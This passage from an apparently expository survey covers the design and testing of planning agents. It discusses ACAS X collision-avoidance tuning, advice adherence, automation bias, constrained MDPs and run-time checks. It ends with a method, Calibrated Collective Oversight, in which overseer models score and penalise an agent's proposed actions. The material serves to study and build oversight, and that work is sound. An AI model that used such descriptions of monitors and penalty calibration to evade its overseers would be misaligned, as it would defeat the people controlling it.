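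A supervisor could use such a tool to search for clips in which the courier gets from the gate to the door without touching the flowers. If the tool finds none in a garden that has a path, something is wrong. The supervisor must also check that the recorded runs include such a garden, since otherwise an empty result is not evidence of a problem.

Some explanations have helped people find faults. Rachum and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Olson and colleagues with a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. The share of non-experts who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90% when they saw altered game situations in which the agent would have acted differently. But Rachum and colleagues also cite ALMANACS, a benchmark in which a language model had to predict another model's behaviour. None of the explanation methods tested led to better predictions than giving no explanation.

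Rachum and colleagues propose to judge explanations by whether they lead to repairs. In their planned benchmark, a language model that writes code receives a broken agent and an explanation tool, and tries to fix the agent. The score is how well the repaired agent performs. In a control condition, the model works without the explanation tool. The benchmark has no results yet, and they acknowledge that what helps a language model may not help a person.

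### Comparing a new version with the old one

Many release decisions are about changing an agent that people already use. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied how well people judge such changes. Their 280 participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid and corrected its moves. The system then switched to whichever of several ready-made policies agreed best with the corrections. This happened five times, and most participants could reject the new policy each time.

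One group saw the old and new policies side by side on the board where they had given the corrections. Another group saw them on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. When an update had made the agent worse across a set of 18 boards, the first group rejected it only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than chance, while the second group rejected it 72.7% of the time.

Participants who saw the original board, however, were better able to judge whether the agent had improved on that board, and found it clearer how their corrections had changed the agent. Overall satisfaction was about the same in both groups. A designer who tests a fix only on the board where the fault appeared will therefore see a clear and reassuring result, but may learn little about how the agent behaves on other boards.

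One limitation is that the researchers used the true scoring rule to choose the revealing board. If the courier's designer forgot to include flowers in the scoring rule, software that compares scores may pick a garden where the two versions differ in speed. It would be safer to include gardens where the routes differ most, whatever the scores, and let a person look at them.

### A release procedure

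No experiment has tested a complete release procedure for planning agents, but the results suggest that one should begin with scenario tests. The designer lists situations the agent will meet, including inconvenient ones, and writes down the acceptable behaviour for each before running the agent. For the courier, the list might include a flower bed with a short way round, one with a long way round, a path closed for building work and a garden where the only route crosses the flowers. Writing the expected behaviour down first makes it harder to accept a strange route just because the robot took it.

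The next step is to search for counterexamples. A program can generate thousands of gardens and report any in which the courier crosses a bed that it could have avoided. If the specification is in STL, the program can also measure how close a run comes to breaking a rule. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing reviewers runs that only just obey the rule, such as one that skirts the edge of the bed. In a small model, the program can check every state. In a larger one, a search that finds no counterexamples doesn't rule them out in the states it didn't check.

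A second reader, who did not write the specification, should then look for a failure. The instruction should be "Find a way for the robot to obey this and still do damage", which is what the participant with the suicidal robot did. Asking "Is this all right?" invites the yes that participants gave too readily in Siu and colleagues' experiment. The reader should hand in a bad run, or a list of the runs they tried, rather than a confidence rating. The same instruction would suit someone reviewing a language model's plan.

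Both STL studies suggest that auditors, lawyers and others who look for rule-breaking at work might be good at checking specifications, but neither tested this. The benefit of a second reader is also uncertain. If each reader misses 60% of faulty rules and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 36%. But if both tend to look for runs that succeed, they will often miss the same faults, and the figure will be higher.

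### An acceptance criterion

The designer should define what counts as passing before seeing the results, and should define it by outcomes instead of total reward. If the test uses total reward, a courier that damages flowers can pass with a high score because its reward function has no penalty for the damage.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, provide one possible starting point. They compare an agent with two reference values. The baseline value, V₀ here, is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value, V⊥, is what they would get from a course of events that has nothing to do with their preferences, such as a world rearranged at random. Performance V is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

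V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V₀

An agent that is catastrophic to degree η = 0 does no better than having no agent. At η = 1, it has undone everything that made the world better for people than a random arrangement. In Marklund and colleagues' grid example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so performance of 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree 0.5. The agent can still collect positive reward at that level, but its performance counts as catastrophic because things would have gone better without it.

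Suppose the householder would take 30 extra steps to save the flowers. If nobody deploys the courier, the parcel stays at the gate and the flowers survive, which we can count as 0. Route B is worth 12, which is better than not deploying the courier. Route A is worth 16 − 30 = −14, which is worse. If a randomly rearranged garden were worth −200, route A would be catastrophic to degree 14/200, or 0.07, which makes it harmful but far from a catastrophe.

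The baseline value gives a sensible minimum for release, which is that the agent should do better than no agent. The definition is not a full acceptance criterion. Marklund and colleagues intend it for theoretical work, and their measure of performance averages over everything the designer is unsure of before building the agent, so it rates a way of designing agents rather than a finished policy. The measure also requires the true reward function. A designer who has forgotten the flowers would value route A at 16 and conclude that it is well above the minimum. The orthogonal value is even harder to calculate, because it depends on the shortest computer program that generates a course of events.

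Averages can also hide rare disasters. A courier that scores 12 in each of 99 gardens and −500 in the hundredth, where it causes damage, still averages 6.88, which is above zero. The criterion therefore needs a limit on single outcomes as well as a minimum for the average. For the courier it might read: "In 300 gardens drawn at random from the delivery area, the robot does better on average than leaving the parcel at the gate, and it never crosses a bed that it could have avoided with 30 or fewer extra steps."

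A clean result is stronger evidence when it comes from more tests. If the robot wrongly crossed a flower bed in 1% of gardens, the chance of seeing no crossings in 300 tests would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean result is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1%. But if only one garden in ten has a flower bed, the tests include about 30 relevant cases, and the robot could still be crossing beds in nearly 10% of the gardens that have them. The designer should therefore sample extra gardens with beds.

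If the courier fails and the designer changes the reward function, the next round needs new gardens, because the designer has seen the old ones and may have adjusted the rewards to suit them. Simulated gardens are also useful for tuning a policy, but a garden used for tuning no longer counts as a test, for the same reason.

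## Tuning a policy that advises people

The courier carries out its own policy, but some planning agents only give advice. The collision-avoidance system in an airliner tells the pilots to climb or descend, and the result depends on whether they do so and how quickly. The designer therefore has to penalize alerts as well as bad outcomes, because pilots may stop trusting a system that alerts them too often.

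Large commercial aircraft worldwide must carry a collision avoidance system. Since 1993 this has been the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), the last safeguard when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. Engineers wrote its rules by hand over several decades. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) reports that nobody remembers the reasons for some of these rules, and that correcting one part had unexpected effects on others. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) notes that version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained few changes.

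Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed that engineers model how aircraft and pilots behave, assign costs to the outcomes and let a computer work out the advice. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on a system of this kind, ACAS X, in 2009. ACAS Xa is the version meant to replace TCAS on airliners.

### How ACAS X computes its advice

ACAS X models an encounter between two aircraft as an MDP. In *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software*, Lepird (2015) lists five state variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the advice currently on display and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. The actions are the possible pieces of advice, including no advice. For example, the system can tell the pilots to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and later strengthen this to 2,500 feet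 per minute or reverse it to a descent.

The objective is to keep the expected total cost as low as possible, which is the same as maximising reward with the signs changed. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, used these costs in an early version:

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| First alert | 0.01 |
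| Strengthening the advice | 0.009 |
| Reversing the advice | 0.01 |
| Each time step without an alert | −0.000001 |

In a near mid-air collision, the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. If we ignore later changes to the advice, an alert is worth giving only if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than one percentage point. The tiny negative cost favors ending the alert once the danger is over.

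Dynamic programming finds the best advice by working backwards from the moment when the aircraft meet horizontally. With k steps to go, the expected cost of giving advice a in state s is

Jₖ(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · min Jₖ₋₁(s′, a′)

C is the immediate cost and T is the probability that the next state will be s′. The sum covers all possible next states, and "min" selects the lowest-cost advice a′ in each. At k = 0 the cost is 1 if the aircraft are within 100 feet vertically and 0 otherwise. From these values the computer can work out the costs one step earlier, then two steps earlier, and so on. It stores the results in a table, and the system on board looks up the lowest-cost advice once per second.

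Altimeters and other sensors make errors, so the system keeps a list of possible states with a probability for each and averages the cost of each action over them. If the other aircraft is above with probability 0.7 and below with probability 0.3, the cost of "descend" is 0.7 times its cost in the first case plus 0.3 times its cost in the second. This is an approximation because it assumes the state will be known exactly from the next step on, but an exact solution would take far too much computation.

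In one simulated encounter, the expected cost was 0.046 for giving no advice, 0.055 for "climb" and 0.044 for "descend". The system told the pilots to descend, although the expected cost was only 0.002 lower than for giving no advice. TCAS gave the same advice six seconds later, too late to prevent a near collision.

The computer calculates the policy directly, so bad advice cannot come from poor learning, as it could in Booth and colleagues' experiment. Engineers can look for the fault in the costs, the model or the approximation.

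### Nine rounds of tuning

Holland and colleagues describe how engineers adjusted the costs of ACAS Xa over fifteen months. Each round had the same steps:

1. Analysts set targets for safety, for disruption to air traffic and for how acceptable the advice is to pilots.
2. They choose the costs by hand or with an automated search.
3. A computer calculates the table of advice.
4. Simulations put ACAS X and TCAS through the same encounters.
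5. Analysts compare the results, rank the faults and work out which costs are responsible. They then return to step 2, sometimes with a new kind of cost.

The safety figures come from millions of encounters generated by a statistical model of nine months of US radar data. The analysts measured disruption by replaying more than 100,000 real encounters recorded around busy airports.

Every version was much safer than TCAS in simulation, but pilots would probably not have accepted the first, because it reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed itself ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict.

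Pilots raised concerns about reversals when TCAS was new, because contradictory instructions are surprising and confusing. They had the same concern about "crossing" advice, which sends an aircraft through the other's altitude. Crossing is sometimes the safest option, but pilots are reluctant to climb towards an aircraft above them. For controllers, the main problem was advice that took aircraft away from their cleared altitudes unnecessarily. More than 80% of TCAS alerts occur in normal operations, and about half occur when aircraft pass each other with an intended vertical gap of 500 feet.

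| Problem | Early versions compared with TCAS | Change to the costs | Ninth version compared with TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals | Nearly five times as many | Higher cost for the first, infinite cost for any further one | 65–68% fewer |
| Crossings | 54% more | Costs that favour crossing only when the aircraft are closing fast vertically | 53% fewer |
| Disruptive climbs and descents | More | Higher cost for any alert, plus a cost that grows with the change in vertical speed | 28% fewer |

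No gain in safety can outweigh the infinite cost, so the system will not reverse its advice a second time, even in an encounter where that would prevent a collision. The other changes still let the system weigh costs against safety. With the third change, ACAS X tends to start with gentle advice and strengthen it if necessary, and as a side effect it strengthens its advice 6% more often than TCAS. TCAS more often starts by advising a climb or descent and then weakens that advice. It did so more than 9,200 times in the recorded encounters, compared with 14 times for ACAS X.

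These results measure what pilots and controllers dislike, not how they react to the new system. Some pilots flew early versions in a simulator, but broader trials with people were still to come in 2013.

The analysts also plotted slices of the policy table, such as all the advice for two level aircraft approaching head-on. One plot showed that TCAS always alerts when the aircraft are 500 feet apart vertically and that ACAS X does not. Kochenderfer and colleagues had warned in 2010 that engineers might not be able to understand the computed logic directly, and that regulators would then have to trust the method that produced it.

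### Choosing what the search should aim for

Adjusting costs is slow, whether by hand or by automatic search. Lepird reports that testing one set of costs took about 20 minutes on 512 computers. The search therefore uses a surrogate model, a statistical approximation fitted to the results so far, to predict which costs are worth testing next.

An automated search also needs a single score to maximise. Lepird's search adjusted the eight most important costs and combined twelve measures of performance into a weighted sum. The designers thus had to choose both the costs, which determine the advice, and the weights, which determine which costs the search prefers.

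Lepird first set the weights by intuition and ran the search for several weeks. The team then showed five of the best designs to the FAA, a European research programme, potential manufacturers and pilot associations, and asked which designs they preferred. An algorithm inferred the weights that best explained these preferences, allowing for some inconsistent answers. The search then continued with the new weights. Six of the twelve measures changed as follows:

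| Measure | Weight before | Weight after | Average result before | Average result after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 | 0.054 | 2.567 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.566 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.093 | 2.227 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.228 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.123 | 0.147 | 0.498 | 0.466 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.059 | 0.464 | 0.427 |
| 9 | 0.170 | 0.037 | 0.136 | 0.148 |
| 12 | 0.050 | 0.232 | 0.0147 | 0.0143 |

The experts had said that measures 1 and 2 were better than they needed to be and 3, 4 and 12 should improve. All three did, though measure 12 improved by only 3% after its weight more than quadrupled. Measure 9 lost most of its weight and rose by 9%, which is worse if low values are better for it too. Lepird also points out that this was not a controlled comparison. The second search started where the first had stopped, so some improvement was likely anyway.

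A smaller test, with only two measures, shows how far off intuitive weights can be. Lepird's initial weights were 0.99 for near collisions and 0.01 for alerts. After an expert compared designs in pairs, the weights were 0.51 and 0.49. The search with the original weights had concentrated on safety and given too little weight to the number of alerts.

Comparing finished designs is easier than choosing weights in the abstract, but the experts can choose only among designs the search has found. Lepird examined the traffic alerts that warn pilots of nearby aircraft and found that the best approach was to change the rule for issuing them and then retune it.

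Outsiders cannot check the balance the experts settled on. Lepird did not name the twelve measures, to avoid putting the sponsor's priorities "on public trial". In *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, Stroeve notes a similar gap in the published standard for ACAS Xa. One volume defines 362 algorithms over 489 pages, but the standard omits the MDP and the reward function behind the tables.

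### How ACAS X compares with TCAS

The usual measure of safety is the risk ratio, the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues give a second set of figures, from 1.5 million simulated encounters in which both aircraft carried the system.

| Measure | Figures from | TCAS | ACAS X |
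|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | Holland and colleagues | 3.60% | 1.48% |
| Risk ratio, near collisions caused by the advice | Holland and colleagues | 1.62% | 0.81% |
| Risk ratio | Lee and colleagues | 0.80% | 0.28% |
| Share of encounters with an alert | Lee and colleagues | 51% | 42% |

Both studies found that ACAS X cuts the remaining risk by more than half, but they agree less about alerts. Holland and colleagues report a reduction in alerts of 59% in one place and 50% in another, while Lee and colleagues' figures amount to a reduction of 18%. The choice of encounters probably explains much of the difference. Holland and colleagues counted alerts in encounters recorded by a programme that monitors TCAS advice, so their sample contains many situations in which TCAS is known to alert and is less suited to finding those in which only ACAS X would.

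Lee and colleagues mainly wanted to find the encounters that are still dangerous. Random simulation seldom produces a near collision, so they used a search program that controls the simulation's random events. Each step scores the logarithm of its probability, and a run that ends without a near collision scores minus infinity. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the run with the highest total is the most likely path to a near collision. The method needs only a working copy of the software, so it suits systems too complicated to analyse from the inside.

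Any such test and the tuning itself depend on the simulator. Engineers often simulate an encounter without altimeter errors and then add a random error to the final distance between the aircraft. Stroeve points out that an error during the encounter can also change the advice. When Stroeve simulated the errors throughout, the estimated probability of a near collision in encounters with horizontal turns rose by 5.6% for TCAS and by 63% for ACAS Xa. One possible explanation is that engineers tuned ACAS Xa in simulations that used the shortcut, so its costs suit the simulator better than real flights. Stroeve therefore wants regulators to validate the system by sufficiently independent methods.

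### Where ACAS X stands today

ACAS Xa has regulatory approval in Europe, but airlines don't have to use it. EUROCONTROL's *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report* (2022) evaluated a proposed change to the system on European encounters, and EUROCAE (2023) announced a revised technical standard. *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2024), from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, then proposed rules for introducing the system. Under the resulting regulation, which took effect on 10 March 2025, aircraft with room for more than 19 passengers, or with a take-off weight above 5.7 tonnes, must carry either ACAS Xa or version 7.1 of the older system (Aviacionline, *Nuevos sistemas ACAS Xa aprobados para el espacio aéreo europeo*).

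In the United States, a technical order for ACAS Xa equipment took effect in February 2020, and the FAA stopped accepting applications for new TCAS II equipment in March 2022. But according to undated FAA slides, nobody had applied for certification under the new order, and a revised version was under review.

US lawmakers have since turned to collision avoidance more generally. A House bill from February 2026 would extend equipment requirements to more aircraft (congress.wiki, 2026). *US lawmakers reach agreement on mandatory ADS-B In following fatal Washington collision* (Noëth, 2026) reports that in November negotiators agreed in principle that aircraft that broadcast their position by a system called ADS-B must also be able to receive such broadcasts. ACAS X can use these signals to locate other aircraft more precisely, but the agreement concerns the receivers, not the software that gives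 advice.

### Pilots who respond late or not at all

To calculate the effect of "climb", ACAS X needs a model of how pilots respond to that advice. In the simplest model, the pilot always responds after a fixed delay. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer compared this model with ones in which the response is random. In these, a pilot who hasn't yet responded to a first alert does so with probability 1/6 at each step, for an average delay of five seconds.

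When the advice changes, the pilot in the simpler random model follows the new advice with probability 1/4 and otherwise ignores all advice. In the more detailed random model, a pilot who is already descending may keep descending for a while after the advice changes to "climb". The policy computed from the detailed model allows for this delay by reversing its advice earlier.

The researchers ran each policy on half a million simulated encounters, with pilots who matched its model and pilots who did not. The table shows near collisions per 100,000 encounters.

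| Advice computed for | Pilots with a fixed delay | Pilots who respond at random (simpler model) |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots with a fixed delay | 5.8 | 14.0 |
| Pilots who respond at random (simpler model) | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| TCAS, for comparison | 11.3 | 26.9 |

Planning for unreliable pilots has almost no downside if they turn out to be reliable, and halves near collisions if they don't. The test favours this policy, though, because the unreliable pilots behaved exactly as its model predicted.

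ACAS X can also adjust to the pilot during the encounter. It can infer whether the pilot intends to comply by comparing the aircraft's vertical speed with the speed that compliance would produce and updating the probability of compliance by Bayes' rule. In one simulated encounter, it advised the pilot to descend and strengthened the advice two seconds later. Ten seconds after the pilot began to respond, the system estimated the probability of compliance at 0.95.

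Stroeve's simulations suggest that differences in how pilots respond usually add more risk than any other factor, and that their effect is much larger than the difference between TCAS II and ACAS Xa.

A late response can be worse than none. In one of Stroeve's encounters, two aircraft were descending, and ACAS Xa told one of them to level off. When both pilots responded normally, the aircraft passed 659 feet apart vertically. When the pilot who should have levelled off did nothing, the system redirected the other aircraft and they passed 450 feet apart. But when that pilot responded slowly, the aircraft was just starting to level off when the system reversed its advice and told the pilot to descend. By then the other aircraft had begun to climb, and the two nearly collided.

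### Advice that people follow only in part

Like pilots, other people often depart from advice. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a field experiment in which merchants at a car-parts retailer overrode a forecasting tool 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.8%. It also cites the World Health Organization's finding that long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness can be as low as 50%.

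Their model of adherence needs only one extra number, θ, the probability that a person follows the advice at any given step. With probability 1 − θ, the person does what they would have done anyway. The behaviour that results is

π_eff = θ π_alg + (1 − θ) π_base

where π_alg is the recommended policy, π_base is the person's usual policy and π_eff is the mixture that people carry out in practice. One might expect the mixture to do better than the worse of the two policies, but it can do worse than both.

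Suppose some demanding advice has two steps. It yields 10 if the person follows both, 0 if they follow only the first, and 5 if they ignore it from the outset. A modest alternative yields 6 if followed and 5 if not. With adherence θ at each step, the expected results are

demanding: 10θ² + 5(1 − θ)

modest: 6θ + 5(1 − θ)

The demanding advice is better if 10θ² is greater than 6θ, so θ must be above 0.6.

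| Adherence at each step | Demanding advice | Modest advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.8 | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| 1.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 |

When adherence is below 0.5, the demanding advice is worse than no advice, because too many people take the first step and then stop. A planner that assumes full adherence uses only the last row, so it always recommends the demanding option.

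The 0.6 threshold applies only to the second step. If people take the first step with probability p and then the second with probability q, the demanding advice yields 10pq + 5(1 − p) on average and the modest advice yields 5 + p. The demanding advice is better whenever q is above 0.6, whatever p is. Low uptake is therefore no reason to avoid demanding advice, as long as more than 60% of those who start also finish.

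Average adherence can also be misleading. If half the people always follow advice and the other half never do, average adherence is 0.5, but the demanding advice yields 7.5 and the modest advice 5.5. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that their method gives the best advice when a person decides at random at each step. They leave open whether it also does when a person decides at random once for the whole run.

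In one of their examples, the usual policy is worth 0.5 and the recommended one 0.55. With adherence of about 0.48, the resulting mixture of the two is worth only 0.27, and the recommendation does better than no advice only if adherence is above 0.95. They also prove that for any level of adherence between 0 and 1, there are problems in which advice designed for perfect adherence does worse than no advice by an arbitrarily large margin.

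Lepird mentions a real accident with this structure, the 2002 collision over Überlingen, Germany, in which TCAS and an air traffic controller gave contradictory instructions. One crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed the same source.

The remedy is to include θ in the planning problem. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that the resulting problem reduces to an ordinary MDP, which standard methods can solve. The best advice for a given θ is never worse than the usual policy, since the planner can always recommend what people already do. But the designer needs an estimate of θ and a record of the usual policy, including what people do in situations they rarely reach without the advice.

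Changing the advice may also make people more willing to follow it. Warehouse workers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba often rejected the box sizes that an algorithm recommended, sometimes because they could fold or compress the goods to fit a smaller box. When researchers adjusted the recommendations that workers were likely to overrule, overruling fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%.

*Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Mate, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner used in a public-health project in India. A charity sends automated voice messages with health information to pregnant women and new mothers. Many of them stop listening, and staff can phone only a few each week. The planner models each woman as a small MDP, estimates from past records how much a call would change her listening, and recommends whom to call.

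The researchers randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups for seven weeks. Staff called the women the planner recommended in one group, called women in a fixed order in another, and made no such calls in the third. The planner's recommendations reduced the drop in listening to the messages by about 30% relative to the other groups. The researchers did not measure whether the women's health improved.

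### When to override a person

People may also follow advice but be unable to benefit from it. A strong chess program might recommend a move that wins only if the player finds several difficult moves afterwards. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (April 2026), Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues tested whether an assistant does better by recommending moves that suit the player.

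Their method compares two quantities. V(s) is the player's expected result from position s if nobody intervenes, and Q(s, a) is the expected result if the assistant plays move a and the player continues alone. The benefit of intervening is

Δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If the assistant may intervene only once in a game, it should do so in the position where the best available Δ is largest. Future positions are unknown, so a practical version intervenes whenever Δ exceeds a threshold. The researchers estimated both quantities with a neural network that predicts how players of a given rating move and how their games end. They trained it on 256 million positions from online games.

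In simulations with a single intervention, this method did better than the chess engine Stockfish at every skill level. The difference was more than 2 percentage points for weak players (rated 800) but only about 0.3 for strong ones (rated 2400). With more frequent interventions, Stockfish eventually did better, because the player had fewer chances to go wrong between Stockfish's moves. The new method stayed ahead for weak players even when the assistant made as many as half of the moves, but for strong players its advantage ended at about one move in twenty.

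The researchers then recruited 20 players from chess clubs, who played 600 games. Each player started ten games after a move chosen by the new method, ten after a Stockfish move and ten after a typical human move. For players rated below 2000, the new method led to significantly better results than either alternative, and for the weakest group its lead over Stockfish was more than 35 percentage points. For the strongest players, it did no better than Stockfish.

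These differences are much larger than an assistant would achieve in ordinary games. The researchers selected positions in which their model predicted an advantage of at least 20 points, because they would otherwise have needed tens of thousands of games. Players also could not refuse the assistant's move, which was already on the board when play began, so the experiment shows which moves people can use but not which advice they would accept.

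### Relying on advice too much

The adherence model treats refusal as a loss because it assumes the advice is right. People can also trust advice too much, which is called automation bias. *Proactive Decision Support using Automated Planning* (Vadlamudi, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2016) refers to the two kinds of error this bias causes. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem because the system gave no alert, and a commission error by following wrong advice.

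Adherence alone can't reveal either error. Suppose the modest advice from the earlier example is wrong one time in ten, and following it then yields −10. Someone who always follows it averages 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 10 = 4.4, less than the 5 they would get without advice. If they recognise and refuse half of the wrong advice, they average 5.15 with 95% adherence. Someone who refuses 5% of the advice at random has the same adherence but averages only 4.43.

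Overrides by merchants at the car-parts retailer increased profits on products with growing sales, for which the software had little past data, but reduced profits on products in decline. Allowing overrides only for products with growing sales would probably have worked better than banning them or allowing them all.

A designer can measure over-reliance in simulator trials by giving some wrong advice and counting how often people follow it, and by leaving out some necessary alerts and counting how often people notice the problem themselves. Most of the figures for ACAS X come from simulations with modelled pilots. These simulations can show what happens when a pilot ignores good advice, but not whether a real pilot would recognise bad advice.

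Advice that is correct at each moment can still keep people from reaching their goal if they follow it without considering the whole task. Stroeve simulated remotely piloted aircraft that used a related system, ACAS Xu, to stay well clear of other traffic. In one encounter, two aircraft flew at the same speed on converging courses. The remote pilot followed the guidance strictly and turned back and forth without ever getting past the other aircraft. A pilot who kept the purpose of the flight in mind could slow down or pass behind the other aircraft.

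Another remedy is to let the person plan first. In RADAR, a system by Vadlamudi and colleagues, a commander plans the response to a fire, and the software looks for "landmarks", states that every successful plan must pass through. For example, every plan for a large fire needs big fire engines, so the software alerts the commander when too few are available. The commander stays in practice at planning and isn't given a finished plan that could be accepted without reading it.

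This makes commission errors less likely but does little about omission errors. Landmarks are necessary for success but don't guarantee it, so a plan can raise no alerts and still fail. A commander who has come to expect alerts may take the absence of one as approval.

The researchers did not test for over-reliance. All seven people they surveyed found the alerts relevant, and six felt in control of the planning. Four wanted an alert to stop a faulty plan from going out, and three wanted a warning they could override.

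## Limits, stop commands and the planner's response to them

Unlike an advisory system, the courier robot acts on its own, so to keep it off the flowers, its designer has to build a limit into the planning problem or add a mechanism that stops it on the way. A planner may account for a possible stop when it chooses a plan, and that plan isn't always the one the supervisor wanted.

### Penalties, budgets and run-time checks

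Suppose the path round the flower bed has a shortcut along its edge. The shortcut saves one step, but one time in a hundred the robot slips into the flowers. The householder's penalty for entering the bed is 30, so this risk lowers the shortcut's expected value by 0.3. The shortcut is worth 20 − 7 − 0.3 = 12.7 and the path is still worth 12, so the robot takes the shortcut.

This is correct if the penalty of 30 is meant to be weighed against extra steps. As a limit it is weak, because the robot risks the flowers to save a single step. A penalty above 100 would stop it here, but if the robot slipped only once in a thousand trips, the penalty would have to exceed 1,000. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) notes that a finite penalty is guaranteed to rule out unsafe policies only if every unsafe policy has at least some minimum probability of breaking the limit.

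A constrained MDP keeps the limit out of the reward function. The designer adds a separate cost function C and a budget d, and the planner solves

maximise E[Σ γᵗRₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗCₜ] ≤ d

Suppose the courier robot incurs an undiscounted cost of 1 for entering the bed. With a budget of 0, it has to take the path. With a budget of 0.01, it may take the shortcut. If there is no shortcut and the budget is 0.25, the best policy is random. It takes route A across the flowers on one delivery in four and the path on the rest, for an average of 0.25 × 16 + 0.75 × 12 = 13.

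The designer states how much damage is acceptable instead of setting a penalty for it, so the robot still crosses on one delivery in four if building work lengthens the path. The budget limits only the average damage. One crossing per hundred deliveries is within a budget of 0.01 even if every crossing hits the same householder's roses. The planner also relies on the probabilities in its model. If the robot actually slips three times in a hundred, it will exceed the budget threefold.

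A run-time check works on single actions. *Constraint-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes it as a function that takes the current state and the chosen action and returns either that action or a different one. It can replace a forbidden action with a fixed default or the nearest allowed action. The check doesn't require the reward function or any information about how the policy was produced.

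| Method | What it guarantees | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Nothing by itself; the robot keeps the limit only while breaking it gains less than the expected penalty | A price for each violation |
| Constrained MDP | Average violations within the budget, if the model is right | A cost function, a budget and correct probabilities |
| Run-time check | No action gets through that the check recognises as a violation | A reading of the state, a prediction of what the action will do, and a safe replacement |

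A check can also leave the robot stuck. Suppose the check replaces every move into the flower bed with "stay put", but the policy still leads across the flowers. The policy has one action for each state, so the robot stands at the edge of the bed and tries the same move until its shift ends. Removing the blocked moves from the planner's model fixes this, because the planner then finds the path.

### Limits that no check can enforce

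A check of only the intended move lets the courier take the shortcut, because a slip is never the intended move. *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (Raman, Shagrithaya and Bhatnagar, 2022) gives an exact condition for when blocking actions is enough. Its method comes from a branch of control engineering that divides events into controllable ones, which a program can disable, and uncontrollable ones, such as breakdowns. The program can only disable events, not force them to happen, and the policy chooses among whatever remains.

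In one example, one robot carries items to a buffer that holds a single item, and a second robot empties the buffer. Each robot must deliver an item within five steps of picking it up. The first robot picks up an item while the buffer is full, because the second robot should empty it in time. Then the second robot breaks down. The first can't put its item down and will miss the deadline, and disabling actions can no longer prevent this.

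A program can enforce a limit exactly if no uncontrollable event can turn a permitted history into a forbidden one. If the limit fails this test, the theory gives the closest limit that passes. In the example, the first robot may pick up an item only when the buffer is already empty. Similarly, the courier would have to stay off any square from which it could slip into the bed.

The designer can run this test before any training. It also works for limits on sequences, such as a ban on two right turns in a row in a warehouse with one-way traffic, because a small automaton, much like a reward machine, keeps track of the history. But someone has to list the uncontrollable events, and the test doesn't cover any that are missing from the list, just as a reward function that omits flowers doesn't protect them.

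### Calibrated Collective Oversight

Where nobody can write the limit down exactly, other systems can judge the agent's proposals. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, presented such a method in May under the name Calibrated Collective Oversight. At each step, the agent proposes several actions and gives each a score U. The options always include a default action a₀ that the designer considers harmless, such as doing nothing or handing the decision to a person. Several overseers, which may be small language models or simple rules, also score every option. The penalty for an action is the sum of the differences between each overseer's score for it and for the default:

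Δ(s, a) = Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

The system takes the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Because the differences are absolute, an action that the overseers consider much safer than the default also incurs a penalty. The formula comes from earlier work on avoiding side effects, which treats any large change as suspect.

The designer does not have to choose λ. After each action, the system learns whether it did harm (ℓ = 1) or not (ℓ = 0) and adjusts the weight:

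λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the harm rate the designer will accept and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, each harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. These changes cancel out when there are 19 harmless actions for every harmful one, a harm rate of 5%.

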